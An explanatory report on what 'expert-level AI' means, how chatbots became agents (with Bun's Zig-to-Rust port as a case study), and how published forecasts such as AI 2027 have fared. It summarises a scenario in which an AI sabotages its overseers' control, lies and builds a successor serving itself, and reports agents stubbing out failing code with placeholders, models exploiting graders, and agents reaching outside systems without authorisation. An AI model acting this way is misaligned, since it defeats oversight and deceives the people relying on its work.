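# Near-Term Scenarios of Expert-Level AI and the Evidence For and Against Them

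## What "expert-level AI across many domains" means

An AI system is at expert level in a field if it does the field's professional work at least as well as a qualified professional. Narrow systems of this kind have long existed, and chess programs are the usual example. The current dispute is about whether a single system that could do this across most intellectual work may arrive within a few years. The two sides often have different systems in mind, so much of the dispute is about definitions.

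Today's candidates for expert-level AI are all built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. A chatbot uses such a model to answer a message, then waits for the next one. An agent runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web browser, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

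Most of the argument uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can handle the mental tasks people ordinarily manage, though which tasks and which people remained vague. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that some definitions leave out capability and instead require an economic effect, such as $100 billion in profit. That is an odd threshold because, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points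 out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

### Five things a claim has to fix

A claim that expert-level AI is near can be checked only if the person making it specifies how skilled the expert is, how many domains the AI must cover, how much it must do without human help, what it costs, how fast it works, and the date by which it will exist.

Morris and colleagues grade AI performance by percentile among skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. The comparison group includes only people with the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, so outwriting people who don't know the language doesn't count. They place many older definitions of AGI at Competent and the one in OpenAI's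 charter nearer Exceptional. When two people say "AGI", one may therefore mean a system that matches the median skilled adult and the other a system that matches the top 1%.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets a still higher bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower bar. Their AGI has to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they expressly rule out a comparison with the pooled knowledge of all educated adults. The online essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the highest bar of these, reserving "full" AGI for top-expert performance on essentially all cognitive tasks, and concedes that no human has ever met that standard. The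 comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use. A mathematician with algebra software is much stronger than one with a pencil, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools.

The range of tasks required can affect whether AI counts as expert-level even more than the percentile does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, used a strict rule in its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. "Expert AGI" on the DeepMind grid uses the same percentile but requires it only on most cognitive tasks. A single occupation in which AI fell short could therefore delay AGI for decades under the Institute's rule and make no difference on the grid. Morris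 and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks "most" means, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses its own named milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. SAR covers only AI research, so a system could reach it and still be very bad at contract law. The group's broad milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the post words in two ways: AIs that "can automate all white-collar work", and AIs "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". These are not quite equivalent, because a system that did every office job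 as well as a typical worker, but no better, would meet only the first.

Definitions also differ in how they treat autonomy, or how much the system does alone. The DeepMind paper rates autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but the owner of a very capable system may still choose to use it only as a consultant. OpenAI's charter and SAR include autonomy in their definitions. The Hendrycks definition leaves it out, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, criticizes that definition for not stating whether good performance on request is enough.

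Cost and speed get the least attention, although an AI lawyer that cost ten times as much as a human one would change very little. One milestone Benjamin Todd proposes in *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026) is AI doing most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled human charges. Amodei's picture depends on speed and numbers. According to Fortune (2026), he expects computing clusters in about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of a model, each working at superhuman speed. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, rate a system only on what it could do, so legal or social obstacles to using it don't affect its rating.

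A date means little until the other four are specified. The following three forecasts, for example, are for different things. In January 2026, Amodei said powerful AI might come within one to two years. By October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was giving 2028 or 2029 for AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November, Lifland and colleagues put SAR in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

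| Definition | How good | How broad | Autonomy, cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Autonomy rated separately; actual deployment irrelevant |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Millions of copies at superhuman speed |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Speed on simple tasks is one of the ten domains |
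| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Above the 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Depends on the occupation |
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | Preferable to the world's best human researchers | AI research | No human researchers needed |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Above top human experts | Virtually all tasks | Able to automate all white-collar work |

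### Uneven capability

Percentiles and task counts are harder to apply to AI systems because the systems' relative strengths differ from people's. A current model may solve olympiad mathematics problems but lose track of an instruction from the day before. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged, and it makes any single score misleading.

Suppose someone tests two systems in ten domains, scoring each domain out of 100. System A scores 95 in eight domains and 20 in the other two, while System B scores 80 in all ten. Both average 80. If a general system must score at least 50 in every domain, B qualifies and A does not, even though A scores higher in eight domains.

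Some scoring methods fall between the plain average and the hard floor. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which treats general intelligence as adequacy across all domains together, compares models using power means with a range of exponents. A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores lower the result more. System A drops from 80 to about 70 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and to about 54 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). System B stays at 80 throughout.

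Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100 across ten domains, each worth 10 points. They took the domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that most modern intelligence tests draw on.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
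| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores below half marks in five of the ten domains, and its geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 but a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

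Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that engineers hide the gaps in a model's abilities with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions." A model that cannot store what it learns can still take in a whole codebase through its context window (the text it can consider at one time), and a model with unreliable recall can look things up with a search tool. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality that breaks down on work needing days or weeks of accumulated context. The claim that workarounds fail on such long work is empirical, and better ones could overturn it.

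How much a weak domain matters depends on what is being forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. They also list "Recursive AI", which could run all of AI research and development without people, as separate from AGI and say it might come before or after it. Poor rhythm perception will not stop a system from automating AI research, but failing to retain memories between sessions is a more serious handicap for a researcher. Someone forecasting SAR can therefore ignore some of the low scores in the table, while someone forecasting TED-AI can ignore hardly any.

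### Today's systems under three definitions

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their co-authors Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued that current AI already has general intelligence. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest tier requires literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that frontier language models meet the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

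AI models are harder to place on the DeepMind grid. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent. The models were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but the rating depends on most tasks. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper kept that rating, and he agreed with it in early 2026. He judged the models of that time expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything longer than a couple of days, piloting a drone, or running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them.

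Newer models have probably outgrown parts of that list. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A rating can therefore depend on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model plus its supporting software. However, the grid's definition of "general" includes learning new skills, and in an April interview Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved. Whether the newest models count as Competent depends on how much weight those gaps get and on the required share of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not specify.

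Current AI is still not AGI by the Hendrycks definition, though this is less certain than the scores make it look. In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues project page listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so more recent models have no official score. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent, to beat GPT-5's 57, particularly on memory, but highly doubted that it would get full marks in every domain. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would score 90, which is not enough for AGI. It could score higher only if a grader accepted notes and files outside the model as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would count most such arrangements as contortions, though a company that buys the system to do a job may not care where the memory is stored.

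### Whether AGI has arrived, and whether to keep the word

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023, before the current models existed, that AGI was already here. They argued that generality is what matters and that language models could already discuss almost any topic in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough, because a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is general without yet being good. This objection is somewhat weaker now that the error rate on such problems has fallen.

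After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim. They may still be right, but no one else can check without knowing what criteria they used.

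Chen and colleagues did state their standard, so critics can examine it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) says that they wrongly treat "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as the same, and that the larger problem is the question itself. The difference matters for forecasts because most predictions about jobs or research depend on a system running a long project unaided, which the two lower tiers, as Johnson describes them, do not require. A reader can therefore accept the whole *Nature* argument and still learn little about when SAR will arrive.

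Others criticize the term itself. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no "human level" to match, because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work and AI will be far above them in some respects while still below them in others. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that the word's technical meaning shifted once it spread beyond scientific papers. Some researchers would rather fix the term. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the DeepMind grid offers only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality for agents. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, which brings it closer to the Hendrycks approach.

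Todd would rather people named the specific capability they mean than said "AGI". Examples include automating coding, automating AI research, or doing most remote work at a competitive price. He also objects that claiming AGI is here breeds complacency, because if life then goes on much as before, people will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. He sees some merit in Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" as a single broad replacement, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. But the term doesn't specify which systems would qualify, and hardly anyone searches for it.

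## How chatbots became agents

To do most remote work or automate AI research, a system has to carry out a job from start to finish. A chatbot can't, because it only writes replies and leaves the other steps to the user. For example, the user has to copy the suggested code into a file, run it, and come back with the error message.

In an agent, software takes over the copying and running. The model chooses an action based on the situation and calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another action or stops.

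### Fixing a bug, cycle by cycle

For example, Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had a bug in handling a text format that stores characters in two-byte units. Bun crashed when a piece of text had an odd number of bytes, which left one over. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), reports that the fix was to ignore the leftover byte. An agent might reach that fix as follows, though these steps are invented.

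| Cycle | Action the model chooses | Result it reads next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for the function that reads text | Three files mention it |
| 2 | Open the likeliest file | The code handles bytes in pairs and crashes if one is left over |
| 3 | Write a test that reads text with an odd number of bytes, and run it | Bun crashes, so the test reproduces the bug |
| 4 | Make the function return an error for such text, and rerun the test | Bun no longer crashes, but the test fails because it expects the text back |
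| 5 | Make the function drop the last byte instead, and run all the tests | Every test passes |
| 6 | Stop, and write a summary for the user | None |

In cycle 4 the agent's first fix was wrong, and the test result showed this without human help. A chatbot built on the same model could have suggested either fix, but it would have had evidence of which one worked only if the user tried it and reported back.

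An agent can misjudge when to stop. If the test in cycle 3 had checked only that Bun didn't crash, the agent would have stopped at the wrong fix and reported success. Mistakes like this can add up over hundreds of cycles.

### What made the cycle work

Researchers tried to build agents before they had suitable models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked there on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the project came far too early, because an agent that starts by typing and clicking more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's agents start from a language model that has already learned a lot about web pages and programs from internet text.

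Developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. In Karpathy's example, a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, and three match the answer key. Training makes every step of those three attempts more likely. In a common version of the method, an attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average here is 0.03, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.97 and each wrong one −0.03. Training raises or lowers the probability of every word in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's weight.

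This is a crude way to learn. A successful attempt may include several wrong turns, and training reinforces those too. Karpathy calls it "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work yield a single number at the end. The method therefore needs many attempts, which is practical only if checking each one is automatic and inexpensive.

Code suits RL because automated tests can check whether a program works without anyone having to read it. A business plan has no equivalent test. A company can have another language model grade the plan, but Karpathy warns that the model in training will find and exploit flaws in the grader. He thinks this kind of grading might work for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000.

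Coding had other advantages. The internet is full of example code, the work is almost all text, and programmers can easily undo a bad change. An agent can also run the tests while it works, as in cycle 4, so automatic checks help both in training and in use. According to IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, Karpathy said in an October 2026 post that AI's advantages are clearest where people can express the work as goals, tools and checkable results. Researchers still dispute whether training on checkable work also makes a model better at work that can't be checked automatically.

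Agents also use more inference compute, the computation a model does while working on a task. Shobhit Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can't Read a Clock* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use five to thirty times as many tokens (word fragments) per task as a simple chatbot query. Agents use the extra tokens to read files, try things, and retry after failures.

All of this material has to fit in the model's context window. Karpathy compares the window's contents to working memory, and what the model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A longer window lets an agent keep more of a job's details at hand. When a job doesn't fit in the window, the agent can write notes to a file for itself or other agents to read later. Hendrycks and colleagues call this sort of workaround a contortion, but it lets the work continue.

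Developers call the software around the model "scaffolding". It runs the tools, stores the notes and limits what the agent can access. It can also divide a job among many agents working in parallel, each with its own context window, so that some write code while others look for mistakes in it.

### Why the scenarios depend on agents

Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to do the job. Suppose a task takes a programmer eight hours, two of which she spends working out what to do. A chatbot that answered all her questions instantly would save her at most those two hours. An agent that did the whole task would save all eight, minus the time she spent giving instructions and checking the result. Her employer could also run fifty such agents overnight.

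Predictions that AI will replace office workers or research teams depend on savings on this larger scale. According to a commentary in Observer, the scenario *AI 2027* has coding agents speed up AI research, which leads to better models and then to better coding agents. With chatbots, a person would have to do the work at every stage of this loop, which would limit it to human speed.

The time saved depends heavily on how long checking takes. If the programmer needs six hours to check the agent's work, the agent has saved her no more time than the chatbot did.

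### The Bun port

In May 2026 Sumner used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into runnable software, rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes in Bun. Sumner ran up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and finished in 11 days.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, and agents compiled a second file recording how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Every later agent could consult both. He then tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's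 reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he finds that Claude, like a human programmer, is biased towards accepting its own code.

The process went wrong several times. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder began to undo each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents replaced the faulty functions with placeholders instead of fixing them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He generally corrected the instructions rather than the code, but he was watching for most of the 11 days.

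By 14 May the new version passed all of Bun's tests on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged it into the project. The computation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The models read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens that earlier requests had already processed and cached. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the computation cost about $55,000 per engineer-year, much less than such engineers earn in the United States, but this figure excludes Sumner's own time and all the work after the merge.

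These figures come from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The year of human work is also a guess about work that, by his account, the team would never have done. There is outside support for at least one of his claims, that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release.

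The port is strong evidence that agents can do a very large job, but this job suited them unusually well. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and the tests made more than a million separate checks. Most software projects start without such an exact specification or such extensive tests.

Even those tests missed some regressions (features that worked before the port and broke after it). Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. One was the odd-byte crash. Another came from a line that looks nearly the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that line out of the finished program, and it contained a necessary step. Tests can help an agent avoid a mistake only if someone has written a test that catches it.

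### Shopping, browsing and unauthorised access

Consumer agents have done much worse. OpenAI and the search company Perplexity launched browsers with agents that can operate web pages for the user. Observer reported in April 2026 that both browsers had struggled to attract users, but it gave no usage figures. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy things through its chatbot, produced underwhelming results in a pilot with Walmart. Walmart then had more success with Sparky, a chatbot inside its own app. About half of the app's users had tried Sparky, and their average orders were 35% larger than other users', although keen shoppers may be more likely to try it.

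Observer argues that agents succeed inside services people already use and trust, and fail when people have to adopt new ones. The lack of automatic checks probably matters too. No test can confirm that an agent has bought the right shoes, and the customer finds out only after paying. A shopping agent also saves less work, since buying shoes takes minutes and porting Bun would have taken years of labour.

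According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*, AI companies' own agents reached outside systems without authorisation in several incidents in 2026. One incident involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Karpathy said in October that people were still piecing together what had happened.

### The "year of agents" and the "decade of agents"

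Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others declared 2025 the "year of agents", as the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy told Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He meant something like an employee or intern, and he said companies didn't yet use agents that way because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve.

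Part of this disagreement was about what "agent" means. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he published a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, in which he noted that Karpathy's definition differed from his own. A model that calls tools in a loop can be useful even if no one would hire it as an intern yet.

Karpathy also drew on his recent experience writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small ChatGPT-like system. He had found agents little help. They kept trying to add a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. He concluded that models were bad at writing code that nobody had written before. AI research needs such code, so this was one reason he expected progress to take longer.

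Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months. By January 2026 he was programming mostly by giving instructions in English, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. He called the change a "net huge improvement" but predicted a flood of code that was almost right. In February he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

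Karpathy made these statements before he joined Anthropic in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models. When he made his later statements, he therefore had a closer view of the newest systems and a stake in how people see them. In October he estimated that about 5,000 people had internal access to the most advanced systems, and said that these systems could do in weeks what might once have taken experts years. He added that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift". His numbers are rough guesses rather than survey results.

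The "year of agents" claim now looks roughly right for programming, if a little early, since Karpathy says the big improvement came in December 2025. It was wrong for shopping and browsing. Karpathy's claim that agents didn't work was out of date for much of programming about two months after he made it.

His narrower complaint about unfamiliar code may have held up better. At least, the Bun port doesn't refute it. Even in October 2025 he had found models useful for rewriting one component of nanochat in Rust, because he had a working version in another language and tests to compare against. The Bun port was the same kind of job on a much larger scale.

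Agents also haven't clearly met Karpathy's standard of a hireable intern. In *AI agents still act like 'Day 1 employees,' Glean CEO says*, Kesslen reports that Arvind Jain, who runs the workplace AI company Glean, says even agents with access to the right company data still act like "Day 1 employees", and that nobody is close to replacing experienced workers. Glean sells software meant to supply the missing experience, so Jain has a reason to stress the gap. But in April Hassabis, who has no such product to sell, also listed continual learning among the unsolved problems. How long it will take to solve is much less clear. Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on a general feeling from about 15 years in the field, and he didn't foresee how much coding agents would improve by the end of the year.

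## The published scenarios and how they have fared

A scenario tells a dated story of how AI develops, so readers can compare its early steps with events before the later ones are due. This makes it easier to check than a bare estimate like Karpathy's ten years, which nobody can test until most of that time has passed.

An early step that comes true is only weak evidence for a scenario if almost everyone expected that step. In early 2025, it was safe to predict that AI would write better code a year later. Predicting that China would pull its AI companies into one state-led project by mid-2026 was much riskier, so a scenario that got this right would have earned more trust.

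### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about three each year, and that better algorithms contributed a similar factor. Together they made roughly a factor of ten a year. In his account, four years of such growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He thought a second jump of that size could plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

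In his scenario, automated researchers then do ten years of algorithmic work in a year or less, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) follows before 2030. Rivalry with China pushes the US government to take charge of the project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner's best prediction was about agents. He expected large gains from "unhobbling", or giving existing models tools, memory and time to think, and much of the progress in coding fits that description. He also extrapolated from OpenAI's early revenue growth to project that a single large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure in July, which is close for a naive two-year extrapolation. The alarming steps in his scenario are predicted for later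 dates.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what happens after powerful AI exists. He predicts that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doesn't expect faster progress than that, because experiments take time, clinical trials need patients, and laws and habits change slowly. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

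His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mainly about risks, including AI that escapes control and governments that use AI to seize power. He wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successors without people. According to Observer, he said at Davos that month that the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. The period he gave ends in January 2027. The Bun port was one very large job of this kind, but it needed Sumner's close supervision.

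### *AI 2027*, stage by stage

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would follow from the period before, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, the leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its rivals are three to nine months behind.

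AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents" that can order a burrito but attract few users, while coding agents quietly start to change programming. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of work with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it rises much more slowly than the speed at which AI writes code.

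| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Well-specified coding, under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Research engineering almost at the level of top experts, but weaker judgement about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | All coding, better than the best human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Most of the research, with little useful help from people | 10 |
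| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI research better than any human's | 50 |

In the March row, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because the company is short of computing power for experiments and of good judgement about which ones to run. Even a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold, because roughly half of AI progress comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal rate.

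In the scenario, China centralises its AI work in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain keeps its best models secret, so most of the public and much of the government underestimate them. In September researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their attempts to control it, and in October someone leaks their memo about the findings. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario branches on that decision.

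In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is an excellent adviser, and officials give it more and more authority. The United States and China build robot economies under AI direction, then sign a peace deal that is really a bargain between their AIs. In mid-2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

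In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, catches them lying, and goes back to models that reason in readable English. The first of these models speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, which makes up for the delay. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, this time apparently under human control, though it is unclear which humans will control it. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

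Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending. Their July 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead proposes slowing development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. It is a plan, so it should not be judged as a forecast. Vice President JD Vance read the original scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Slower stories, and an official set

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow work of reorganising firms around those products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains took decades because they required new buildings, new layouts and workers trained for them.

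Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may automate much of AI research, but they doubt that this produces a sudden leap, since removing one bottleneck exposes the next. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying and supervising what AI does. They favour resilience, meaning a society that can absorb accidents and misuse, over emergency measures against a superintelligence.

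Around the time of the AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the first, developers release capable but unpredictable open models. In the second, narrower systems disrupt the workforce. In the third, many moderately capable systems are widely available, and criminal use of them is also widespread. In the fourth, a company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In the fifth, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest.

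| Scenario | Research automation | Adoption | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Ten years of algorithmic progress in one | AI works as a remote colleague | A US government project, in a race with China |
| Amodei | AI soon builds its own successors | Fast in science, limited by experiments and law | Democracies need to stay ahead of autocracies |
| *AI 2027* | Complete during 2027 | Some jobs go in 2026, then robot economies from 2028 | Secrecy and a US–China race |
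| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual, with new bottlenecks | Decades | Ordinary regulation and resilience |
| Government Office for Science | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The official set of scenarios is useful for testing whether a policy would work in several different futures. It is poor evidence about which future is coming, because it ranges from disappointment to AGI and almost any outcome would fit. Readers can still rule out individual scenarios. For example, the Bun port is hard to fit into "AI Disappoints".

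Another reason *AI as Normal Technology* is difficult to grade is that most of its claims concern decades. Todd notes that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Observer estimates that today's effects are 10 to 15% of those existing AI will eventually have, though it doesn't show how it got the number. But *AI 2027* also describes a roughly calm economy in 2026, with a GDP boom at the end of 2027, so the two scenarios make clearly different economic predictions only from then on.

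### The authors grade themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that the measurable predictions in the AI 2027 scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

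At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than taking up 2027. The dates would be slightly later if growth in computing power and staff slows, as the authors expect.

The 65% figure is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower number because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the score. That choice is reasonable, but the score depends a lot on how the predictions are combined.

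The forecast of how much AI would speed up software research did far worse than the rest, with progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline grade hid this, a serious objection because the whole second half of the story depends on that speed-up. An author of *AI 2027* answered that most of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, the authors overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025 because they wrote before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 they thought the true speed-up had reached about the level they had assumed for early 2025. This explains the low score, but it also means they had misjudged the quantity that mattered most to them.

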